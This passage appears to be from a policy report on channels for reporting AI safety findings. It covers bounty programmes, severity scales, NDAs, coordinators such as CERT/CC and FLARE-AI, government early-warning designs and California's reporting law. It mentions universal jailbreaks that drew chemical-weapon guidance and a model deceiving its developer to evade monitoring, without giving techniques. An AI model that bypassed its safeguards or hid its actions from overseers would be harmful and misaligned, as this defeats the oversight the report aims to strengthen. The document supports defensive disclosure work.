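- **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score requires output at the level of a human expert, or a large saving of an expert's time.
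- **Breadth** is how many different targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

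Reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and record the bypass as informational.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used software. A bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same result today would score zero, because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. An outsider who wants a high rating therefore needs to show that other tools can't do the same, which may mean testing several models.

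A technique can score zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, then get the full score once the reporter posts it online. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but if companies used the total score to decide whom to pay or which problem to fix first, they would be rewarding people for publishing. They could avoid this by basing rewards on what a technique would do if it became public.

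The scale may come into wider use. OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system, and both companies have arranged to respond to new bypasses around the clock. For now the scale covers only hacking, and a developer that uses it still grades reports about its own product.

### What Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the disclosure programmes of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the developer of Grok) exclude jailbreaks and concentrate on conventional security problems, such as stealing company data or getting into another user's account. However, Longpre and colleagues found that Google's reward programme covers three of the four types of prompt attack it defines for its AI products, and that Google sends complaints about prohibited content elsewhere.

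Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty because, it says, fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A software bounty works best when an engineer can find a fault and fix it for good, but a model may fail in a slightly different way the next day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on only a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier also partly answers Google's objection, because it stopped one reported technique within weeks, although Anthropic did not show that it stopped related techniques. Even if repairs take as long as Google says, Google still needs to know what is wrong.

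Google tells people to use the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it unsafe, but gets no receipt and can't follow what happens next. A legal form lets the user explain why an answer breaks the law in their country, with a warning that Google may take no action. Both tools are for reporting individual answers, so neither has a suitable place to explain a technique that produces thousands of them.

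SpaceXAI asks people to email reports about its models to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address and received only an automated reply. He had attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

Staff may have read the message and fixed the problem without telling Barton-Cooper, and one email isn't enough to judge how SpaceXAI treats reports in general. But he was an experienced tester with evidence of a severe failure, so his report was about as credible as a stranger's can be. Someone with less evidence has little reason to expect a better response.

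### Secrecy, grading and legal risk

Companies have a sound reason to ask for confidentiality. If a tester publishes a working bypass before the company has fixed it, criminals can use it the same day. Universal jailbreaks sometimes work on several companies' models, so a bypass that one company has fixed may still work on another's model. Testers may also have dangerous answers on their own computers. An application process lets the company choose who does this work, and a reward gives the finder an alternative to selling the bypass to criminals.

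Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is dangerous, but object that the agreements last indefinitely and cover too much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (April 2026) puts "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under NDA. Anthropic's weapons programme forbids participants to disclose bypasses without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether someone who has signed an agreement could warn another company whose model has the same weakness. A government might also never hear of the problem unless the developer reports it.

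Some capable people may refuse to take part on these terms. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biological bounty, most reactions on the technology forum Hacker News were critical. One commenter said the task was exactly their line of work but that signing an NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments are poor evidence of how many experts stay away, and OpenAI hasn't said how many applicants withdrew. The terms matter most to researchers who are still building a reputation, because they may spend weeks on a bypass and never be able to show anyone the result.

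Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover harmful answers and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They would also permit reports to governments and other affected developers. This would protect the dangerous details about as well as the current terms do. A general description could still help attackers a little, since knowing that a universal jailbreak exists gives them a reason to search for it, but companies already reveal this when they announce that they have paid a bounty.

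Another complaint is that developers grade the reports themselves, usually with criteria that outsiders can't see. A company that has advertised strong safeguards may not want to admit that someone has defeated them. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, finds that the companies listen but dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and never guarantee that they will act.

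A company could also have honest reasons to disagree. Its biologists may see that a frightening answer contains a mistake that would make the procedure fail. But a reporter who gets only a rejection cannot tell whether it reflects expert judgement or a wish to avoid embarrassment. Publishing the criteria would help, and so would an appeal to an independent expert, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports for every company.

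Fear of lawsuits may keep some companies silent. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help an injured person prove negligence. For example, if a company received a detailed warning about a safeguard bypass in March and did nothing, and a criminal used that bypass in June, the victims' lawyers could cite the warning as evidence that the company knew of the risk.

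Ignoring a report does little to protect a company from liability, however, because the sender still has the email and an automated reply helps to show that it arrived. A court might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated and made a reasonable mistake. Fear of liability is a better reason for not inviting reports at all, or for accepting them only from people who have signed an NDA, than for ignoring the ones that arrive.

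Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer little direct evidence that any company has ignored a report for legal reasons. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after public criticism. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but it does not explain why SpaceXAI failed to answer an email six months earlier. That failure may have had more to do with staffing.

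### Passing reports between companies

A bypass that works on one company's model may work on others. Anthropic encourages people who find a security flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. This is sensible, but reporting would take less work if the first company told the others.

Anthropic argued for this in an early post, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, and said it was testing such a process with other developers. The Frontier Model Forum now runs the main arrangement. It is an industry-supported non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape*, its executive director said the Forum had since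 set up a working system for sharing threat information.

An outsider can't count on this system to deliver a warning. SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, and neither are the Chinese companies whose free models are among the most widely used. The Forum does not publish how often its members share jailbreaks or how quickly they act on them, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked it to. A reporter who tells one member may never learn whether the others heard. The simplest remedy would be for the first company to tell the reporter whom it has warned, and to let the reporter contact any company it left out.

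### When the company could use the idea

Bounties for flaws do not suit someone who has thought of a better way to train a model. OpenAI came closer to inviting ideas in October 2023, when it set up a team to study catastrophic risks and launched a public Preparedness Challenge. It asked entrants to imagine they were malicious and had unrestricted access to its models for text, images, speech and transcription, and to describe the most unusual misuse that was still probable and could be catastrophic. OpenAI offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for using its models, and said it would look for people to hire among the best entrants.

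The challenge showed that a developer could ask outsiders for worrying ideas without requiring a working demonstration. But OpenAI also said that it would publish novel entries, which was odd because they could describe ways to cause a catastrophe. It does not appear to have released the entries or a list of winners, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI learned anything new from the challenge. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for catastrophic risks, came out about two weeks before the challenge closed, so it could not have drawn on all the entries.

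Entrants were also proposing ways to misuse existing models, and OpenAI had good reason to prevent that misuse. But the company could profit from a new training method. If a training run costs $1 billion, a method that halves the cost saves $500 million on that run alone, or 10,000 times OpenAI's top reward for a biological bypass. The company could spend the savings on safety work, but competition would give it a strong reason to train a larger model instead.

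Telling a developer can still be worthwhile. Large AI companies employ many researchers and have probably tried most of the ideas that outsiders send. They can test a promising one quickly and may find that it works only on small models. If it does work, a careful company would have time to prepare for cheaper and more powerful systems before the method became public. The case for reporting is strongest when the outsider has good reason to think that several companies are about to find the method anyway. If they aren't, the report may create the danger that the outsider wanted to prevent.

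The usual confidentiality terms do not help, because they restrict the person reporting and not the company. An NDA may stop that person from telling a university or a government, while the company's researchers remain free to use the method. OpenAI's ordinary terms also let it use customers' feedback without restriction or payment. A lawyer might argue that an emailed warning is not feedback, but few outsiders will want to hire one to do so.

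Companies in many industries refuse to read unsolicited proposals because they could later be accused of stealing the ideas. An AI developer may already be working on a method when a stranger emails to suggest it. If the developer later uses the method, the stranger may sincerely believe it was stolen, and the developer will have trouble proving otherwise.

A dispute in mathematics shows how hard such questions are to settle. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool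 during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could settle the dispute, such as staff messages and training records, though the dispute does not show that OpenAI misused anything. Buckmaster was not reporting a danger, but someone who sent a company a training method would be in much the same position. A dated copy of their email would prove that they had the idea by that date, but not where the company got it.

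A developer could reduce this mistrust by keeping outsiders' ideas away from the teams that train its models. It could name the few people who would read them, promise not to use an idea without the sender's consent, and keep dated records of its own research to show what it already knew. This would be hard to do well, because the people best able to judge a training method usually work on training and cannot forget what they have read. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer such an arrangement in their published bounty terms.

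An outsider who still wants a developer's opinion can leave out the details at first and ask who would read the rest. The answer will at least show whether the company has thought about how to keep such reports confidential. With some training ideas, though, even a summary gives away too much.

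## Reporting to an independent coordinator

A coordinator that doesn't sell AI models can warn several companies about the same bypass without worrying about embarrassing any of them. Because it doesn't train models either, it has nothing to gain from an outsider's idea for cheaper training. It can keep pressing a company after the outsider has lost patience, and publish a warning if the company does nothing. Coordinators have done this work in software for almost forty years, and several groups are now trying to do it for AI.

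### How software coordinators work

CERT/CC opened in 1988, soon after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. It has handled reports of software flaws ever since. Suppose a student discovers that an attacker can make a program for unpacking compressed files overwrite files it shouldn't, and suspects that competing programs have the same flaw.

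The student fills in CERT/CC's Vulnerability Reporting Form, giving the product, the version and enough technical detail for someone else to repeat the attack. They may use a pseudonym, and can ask CERT/CC not to pass their contact details to the software makers. CERT/CC acknowledges the report by email and gives it a tracking number. Staff then check the claim, which may mean reproducing the attack, and decide whether to take the case. They turn some reports down because the flaw is minor or they would have little to add.

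Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff forward the report to the affected makers as soon as practical. They add the makers and the student to a shared online case. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, the makers can talk to one another there without a coordinator relaying each message. CERT/CC may also tell outside experts, makers whose products turn out to be safe, its own sponsors, and critical infrastructure operators it thinks are at risk.

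The embargo normally lasts 45 days from the first report, and CERT/CC then publishes the flaw even if no patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC admits that 45 days is hard for a large company, but says that without a reliable deadline, people who find flaws often feel they must publish to force a company to act.

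Meanwhile the makers write their patches. In CISA's version of the process, according to slides in the Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), the analyst then asks the researcher to check the fix where possible, and can turn to a testing laboratory if the researcher or the maker stops cooperating. The publication date also allows customers time to install the patch.

Each eligible flaw gets a CVE identifier, so that a hospital's IT department and a security company know they are discussing the same problem. Many software makers assign identifiers for their own products, and CERT/CC assigns one when no affected maker can or will. Finally, CERT/CC publishes a Vulnerability Note, which describes the flaw and includes the makers' statements, including any that dispute CERT/CC's assessment. On November 16, 2026, it published a note much like the one the student would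 get, *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)*. Several programs compared file names differently from Apple's file system, which let an attacker overwrite protected files. By then, several makers had already assigned identifiers and issued patches.

A coordinator can also give advice that a software maker would not. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) reports that in 2004 the centre responded to a flaw in the most popular web browser by suggesting that people use a different one. The advice was controversial, and the guide notes that advising people to "use a different bank" would cause far more trouble today.

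### CISA takes over the platform

From 2020, CERT/CC and CISA coordinated their cases on VINCE, a platform that CERT/CC hosted and CISA sponsored. On September 17, 2026, CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself. CISA promised clearer forms, better sorting of reports and more secure file sharing, but did not answer questions about the security improvements (French, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2026). It is moving active cases to VINCE-NT and leaving closed ones on VINCE (Kevin Poireault, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, 2026).

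Since November 17, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT, which sends it directly to the government agency. People can still use the old platform to report to CERT/CC, a university centre. Before the change, the two routes looked much the same to a reporter.

VINCE-NT is also meant for flaws that "may receive a CVE ID". These can include a security hole in the software around an AI model, but probably not a model's surprising skill at a dangerous task, because nothing in the software is broken.

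### From vulnerabilities to flaws

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explained why the methods for disclosing software vulnerabilities fit AI badly. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model biased against older applicants may do a lot of harm without meeting that definition.

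People also expect AI models to make mistakes. A report of one email that a spam filter missed is almost useless to the filter's developer, and even thousands of missed emails may only mean that the filter needs fresh training data. A dependable way to get any email past the filter is much more important. To tell the two apart, the reporter needs enough fairly chosen examples to show that the failure is more than bad luck. The developer may then retrain the model without announcing a new version, after which nobody outside the company can reproduce the original failure.

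Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed a broader category, the flaw, defined as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Each developer would set out that intent and scope in an expanded model card, a public document describing what a model is for and where it fails. If many people began using the model for something else, the card would have to cover that use too. A reporter would submit sample inputs and outputs that contradicted the card. If the developer rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at confidential data that the developer would not show the reporter. Once the developer accepted a flaw, automatic tests would check later versions of the model for it.

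The appeal panel is the best part of this proposal because it addresses the complaint that developers judge their own failures. Organisers tried a version at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, where hundreds of people tested a model against its model card and a panel settled disputes. This showed the procedure could work at an event with agreed rules. A company that had not volunteered might be less willing to accept the panel's decisions.

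The model card is a weaker foundation, since a developer can promise very little in it. Cattell and colleagues noted that the French company Mistral had published a sparse card for a basic model, which left outsiders few promises to test. Their definition also misses some of the most worrying capability findings. It would not cover the chatbot that found an unknown security hole in a router while tidying the router's code, because the chatbot had performed well on a task it was built for.

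### Standard reports and safe harbour

A year later, a group of 34 authors proposed the institutions that such a system would need. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises their plan. Everyone would use a standard report that gives the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policies it violated and a measure of how often the bad output appeared. A central Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need it, which could include training data suppliers, the developer, websites that host the model, companies that build products on it, and government agencies. The centre would also set the embargo for sensitive flaws and decide whether to extend it.

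*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests routing reports by subscription. Meta could subscribe to every report tagged with the name of one of its models, and a government agency to every report tagged as a cybersecurity risk. This would save a lot of work on ordinary flaws, but it would be a poor way to handle a secret, because the reporter would not know in advance how many people had subscribed to the tag.

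Longpre and Appel also wanted developers to offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a careful test of a model may involve both. AI developers that already promise safe harbour usually do so for security research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that asking a model for harmful answers breaks the usage rules, and that the promise may not apply when a company's security programme excludes jailbreaks. This may leave people who test for the most dangerous answers with the least protection.

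Safe harbour also has limits that no company can remove. A developer can promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing a case, and its promise does not bind other developers whose models they test. Someone who has only thought of a training method hardly needs this promise, because they have not tested anyone's system and their problem is what the recipient will do with the idea.

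### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is the most developed attempt so far to build part of this system. It is a free, open-source website that turns a description of an AI flaw into a standard report and offers to send it to several organisations at once. Longpre and colleagues based the design on their survey of 12 reporting systems and on talks with the 49 experts, who came from 32 organisations.

The systems compared had little in common. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had 53. Eight of the systems shared reports with other organisations in some way, and nine had a route to publication. Only Anthropic's security form, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's accepted anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked whether the flaw was already public, although coordinators considered this essential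 for deciding which reports to handle first.

Filling in forms to warn a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Reporters told FLARE-AI's designers they wanted a short form, while the organisations that receive reports wanted a detailed one. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, most of which appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant.

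The form has eight steps. In the first, the reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which of four kinds of report the person will write. The capability finding about routers has harmed nobody, but a criminal could use it, so it would presumably become a vulnerability report.

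In the second step, the reporter can leave contact details and identifies the affected system, or says they don't know which model is involved. In the middle steps, they choose the type of harm and who might suffer it. They rate its severity separately for individuals and for society, since a behavior such as flattery may do little harm to one user but a lot across millions. They also describe the flaw, identify any policy it seems to violate, explain how to reproduce it and attach evidence. They can also say whether and when they plan to publish.

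In the eighth step, the reporter downloads the finished report and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI preselects likely recipients, which may include developers, coordinators and incident databases, but the reporter can change the selection. Someone with a sensitive finding should check this list carefully. The design would give public databases less detail than developers, but even a summary can reveal too much.

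When FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026, most of its automatic delivery did not work yet. Zhu and colleagues described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For the others, it gave the reporter a list of recipients and a file to send. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* named VINCE as one of the systems connected to FLARE-AI. CERT/CC and the university's AI security team would review reports sent to VINCE and, where appropriate, contact the affected companies and issue CVE identifiers.

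This connection matters more than the form, because it puts an outsider's report in front of someone who has handled such cases before. FLARE-AI has no staff to assess a claim and no power to make a company answer. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to many small improvements. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster.

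A form could usefully add a question, similar to the one about child abuse material, on whether a description of the discovery would be enough for a stranger to use it. If the reporter said yes, the form would tell them to type nothing more and would offer them a private conversation with a named person.

### Dangers that have harmed no one

Most incident databases exist to help people learn from past failures, not to take confidential reports. An incident is an event that has already done harm. A capability finding usually starts as a hazard, which is a set of conditions that could lead to an incident.

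The AI Incident Database accepts reports of hazards and allows people to submit them anonymously. But it is a public archive built largely from news stories, so sending it a dangerous finding would be much like publishing it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks incidents and hazards through its monitor. It has also designed a common reporting framework, which the Netherlands and some other countries use to share information internally, but there was no public form when Longpre and colleagues compared the systems.

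MITRE's AI reporting system is more private, with no route to publication, though MITRE shares what it receives with other organisations. But its form is for incidents, mainly attacks on AI systems. An outsider could use it to report that someone had tricked a bank's chatbot, but it has no place for a newly discovered model capability to do the same. These databases are useful later for measuring how often a danger turned into harm, but they are the wrong place to send the first warning.

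### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Besides passing on forms, the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would accept reports about released models all year, after checking who the senders were. It would grade each bypass on a scale drawn up with all the leading developers, and outside specialists would judge whether a frightening answer about a subject such as biology was correct.

Next, the clearinghouse would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for the developers to fix the problem. It could also hold shared examples of jailbreaks for developers to train their filters on. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix.

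Those statistics would also be useful to people who never report anything, such as customers, who currently cannot find out which of two AI companies fixes dangerous bypasses faster. A single severity scale would also make it harder for a company to call the same bypass minor in its own model and alarming in a competitor's.

Other parts of the plan would need work. Identity checks make sense for people who will receive dangerous material, but they would drive away some people who only want to hand over what they already have. Making contact details optional, as FLARE-AI does, is better for a first report. Companies may also resist telling the government at once. After what happened to Claude Fable 5 following Amazon's report, a developer might prefer the clearinghouse to wait until the developer's own engineers have checked the claim. Officials could reply that the Amazon case is why they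 want to know immediately.

### An evaluator's rules

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI models, set out how it discloses its findings in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. It normally tells the developer first, and publishes within 60 days unless the two agree to extend the period while the developer works on a fix. If it thinks a problem affects other companies' models, it may warn those companies too.

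These rules apply only to what Transluce calls security vulnerabilities. A behaviour qualifies only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, it could soon give malicious people real help, and a specific fix is feasible. Universal jailbreaks can qualify. Transluce treats most other problems, such as flattery or manipulation, as behavioural flaws and decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. If the problem is an unsolved scientific one, a private warning may achieve little, while publication could help customers choose a safer product.

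Transluce may also skip the advance warning if a developer offers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives developers a reason to promise safe harbour. Other evaluators may adopt similar policies, because AEF-1, an industry standard for independent evaluations, requires evaluators to publish and follow one.

Transluce makes an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good if released, especially when nobody can patch the problem. It can withhold such details indefinitely. This is sensible, but the policy covers Transluce's own discoveries, not submissions from outsiders, so outsiders cannot rely on it as a reporting channel.

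### An idea with no vendor

In the earlier example, someone invents a new order for training texts that halves the cost of training a model. The inventor has no product or version to enter in CERT/CC's form. CERT/CC's staff could not reproduce the result without training models themselves. The affected vendors would be every company that trains language models, so notifying them would give the method to the people best able to use it.

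Because there would be nothing to patch, the 45-day deadline would only set a date for telling everyone else. No CVE identifier would apply, and the public advisory would have to either describe the method or contain almost no information.

CERT/CC has already faced part of this problem. It once issued a note about gradient descent, the standard procedure for training modern AI models, because attackers can use specially altered inputs to fool image classifiers and similar models trained that way. CERT/CC asked whom to contact, since the inventors of gradient descent could not repair other people's products and nobody had a list of the products that used it. The guide concluded that the usual approach of treating the vendor as best placed to fix a problem may not suit some problems in AI.

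Even so, that case was easier to handle than a capability idea would be, because researchers already knew about the weakness and a public note could warn people not to trust a classifier too much. With a method for cheaper training, the danger comes from people learning about it.

Capability findings fall in between. There is usually a developer to notify, so the first steps of coordinated disclosure work well, and CERT/CC already allows itself to warn critical infrastructure operators before publication. But there may be no single moment when everyone is safe. A coordinator would have to decide when enough hospitals had changed their procedures, and some might never do so.

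### The coordinators' reply

Coordinators can answer that their work has always involved more than patches. In CERT/CC's account, people who know about a flaw keep returning to two questions, how to act on it and which other people need to hear about it, and they stop when neither question has a new answer. Both questions also apply to a training idea, though the answer to the second may be "no one" from the start. CERT/CC's policy already lets it delay publication, decline a case or never publish. Coordinators have also adapted before, when software moved from desktop computers to phones, cars and online services.

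A coordinator's independence is even more useful for an idea than for a software flaw. A coordinator with no model to train can ask a few questions, tell a nervous inventor that the idea is old or unpromising, and stop there. If the idea seems serious, the coordinator can look for the right expert without forwarding the inventor's email to a company's training team.

This is a good argument for having a coordinator, though CERT/CC would have to change before it could do the job. Its analysts are experts in software security, and judging a training method takes different experience. It also tends to favour publication, for good reasons that do not apply to capability ideas, which would have to be kept secret by default. The coordinator could review each case every few months and close it if the idea had been published or the inventor's tests had failed.

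### Money and security

Someone would have to pay people to read reports, most of which would lead to no action. The US government has long supported CERT/CC, whose reporting form still carries the words "Sponsored by CISA". Government money can be unreliable. In April 2025 CISA extended the contract for running the CVE programme only at the last minute, which alarmed security teams around the world. The government is also setting up its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, but Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts said officials had oversold it.

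AI companies could easily afford to fund the coordinator, and it seems fair that they should, since the reports would concern their products. But a coordinator that depends on yearly payments from five developers may hesitate to publish a warning that angers one of them. Fixed contributions over several years, paid into a common fund that no single company could leave early, would reduce this pressure. Charitable donors could pay for the work on capability ideas, where the companies' conflict of interest is greatest. This work would probably need only a small staff at first.

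CERT/CC may share information with its sponsors before publication, so an outsider who reports to it to avoid telling a government may end up telling one anyway. Before sending any details, a reporter can ask who will see them.

A coordinator's files would tempt thieves because a collection of unpatched bypasses and untested training methods would be worth far more than any one report. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk. FLARE-AI avoids keeping a central collection by letting people create reports without storing them on its server. This protects FLARE-AI, but each organisation that receives a report must still guard its copy.

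Even security experts can suffer a break-in. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose volunteers find security holes and warn the people affected, had one in 2026 that involved AI agents. Its response team, DIVD CSIRT, listed the attack among its own cases under the title "When, not if". A coordinator for AI should assume that it will be broken into one day, and store as little as it can. For a capability idea, it might keep only a name, a date and a one-line description too vague to use, and leave the details with the inventor until somebody has a good reason to read them.

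## Reporting to a government

A government can make other organisations act on a warning. If a widely sold model helps people forge medical records, neither its developer nor a university's coordination centre can make hospitals check for forgeries, but a health ministry can write to every hospital on the same day and require an answer. Cases like this are the best reason to tell a government, because the people who need the warning have never heard of the discoverer.

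Governments can also lawfully keep a report secret by classifying it, limiting it to officials who have passed background checks, and prosecuting anyone who leaks it. Their intelligence agencies may know whether a hostile state already has the same capability, and can brief allies.

Governments can also act when a company won't. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 because of export controls, which no coordinator could have imposed. The episode also shows the risk of officials acting on a report before anyone agrees how serious it is.

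### The 2024 early-warning design

The fullest design for a government channel is a 2024 proposal for an early-warning system for dangerous AI capabilities. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) is a short version for the US Congress. The proposal divides the work among finders, a coordinator and defenders. The coordinator is a government office that receives, sorts and forwards the finders' reports. Defenders are the agencies and companies that can act on the danger.

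Each kind of danger would have a working group led by one agency. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, might lead the group on nuclear weapons. A report that suggested an urgent threat of hundreds or thousands of deaths would go to the President and the National Security Council.

The full proposal identified four gaps in the arrangements of the time:

- **Evaluation.** Testers had no reliable set of tests, and experts did not agree on which capabilities were dangerous.
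- **Reporting.** Companies feared that officials would leak their trade secrets, and independent researchers had no clear place to send a report.
- **Coordination.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that received companies' mandatory reports, had neither the job of passing them to other agencies nor the resources for it.
- **Defence.** No agency clearly owned newer risks, such as a model that deceives the people running it.

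One of the proposal's two scenarios follows a report from start to finish. Partway through training a model, a company discovers that the model has become much better at finding and exploiting security holes in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA repeats the tests, finds the results alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model. Over the following year, agencies and the company use the model to find such holes so that operators can patch them. When a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, it achieves very little.

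This goes well partly because the developer itself discovers the skill. It controls the only copy of the model, and defenders get a year's head start. An outsider would usually discover the same skill after the model's release, when attackers could already be using it. The system would still help, but officials might have only weeks to warn water companies and power stations, and they would need to know in advance whom to call.

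Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need $8 million a year, three-quarters of it for 15 staff, to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is generous for reports from the five to ten leading developers, which were expected to send most of them. According to the full proposal, independent finders would probably send more reports of lower credibility, some of them important. If an open form brought in 20,000 messages, the same budget would allow $400 for each, enough for an hour or two of an expert's time.

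### What the revocation removed

The design relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to BIS. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. That ended the mandatory reports and removed the best argument for putting the coordinator in BIS, which was that BIS already received them. Revoking it also removed the order's definition of a dangerous model and its instructions to agencies to develop tests. The US AI Safety Institute, which Congress would have funded for testing under the proposal, continued under a new name and with a different emphasis.

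Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting rules, and suggested voluntary agreements in which an agency would promise to keep a company's information confidential and not use it in an antitrust case. They thought an organisation such as MITRE or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute could host a coordinator if the government would not.

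The largest companies now deal with the US government under voluntary commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The accord gives outsiders nowhere to send a report. However, the division of labour in the 2024 design never depended on the executive order, and a future Congress could still adopt it.

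### California's portal

California has the clearest official reporting channel. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) says on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* that developers and members of the public can use its portal to report "critical safety incidents" in confidence. The law requires the form to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

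Most of what an outsider might find does not qualify. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

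A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few kinds of contribution, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

| What the outsider has | Does it qualify? |
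|---|---|
| A chatbot's discovery of an unknown hole in a router | No, because it has harmed nobody |
| A universal jailbreak that produces usable instructions for a chemical weapon | Not until somebody uses them and causes catastrophic harm |
| A leading model's stolen weights, found on a file-sharing site | Only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| Evidence that a model in ordinary use hid its actions from its developer's monitors | Yes, if this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk |
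| An untested training method | No, because no model has done anything |

Only the fourth kind of incident can qualify before anyone gets hurt, and it is the kind an outsider is least likely to see. The evidence would normally be in the developer's own records, although an outsider might, for example, find notes that an AI agent had left for itself on a public website.

The law's definition of a frontier model creates another problem for capability ideas, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If a model takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train, a method that halved the computing needed would produce an equally capable model with 0.8 × 10^26, which the law would not cover. A method that saved more computing could put even more dangerous models outside the reporting system.

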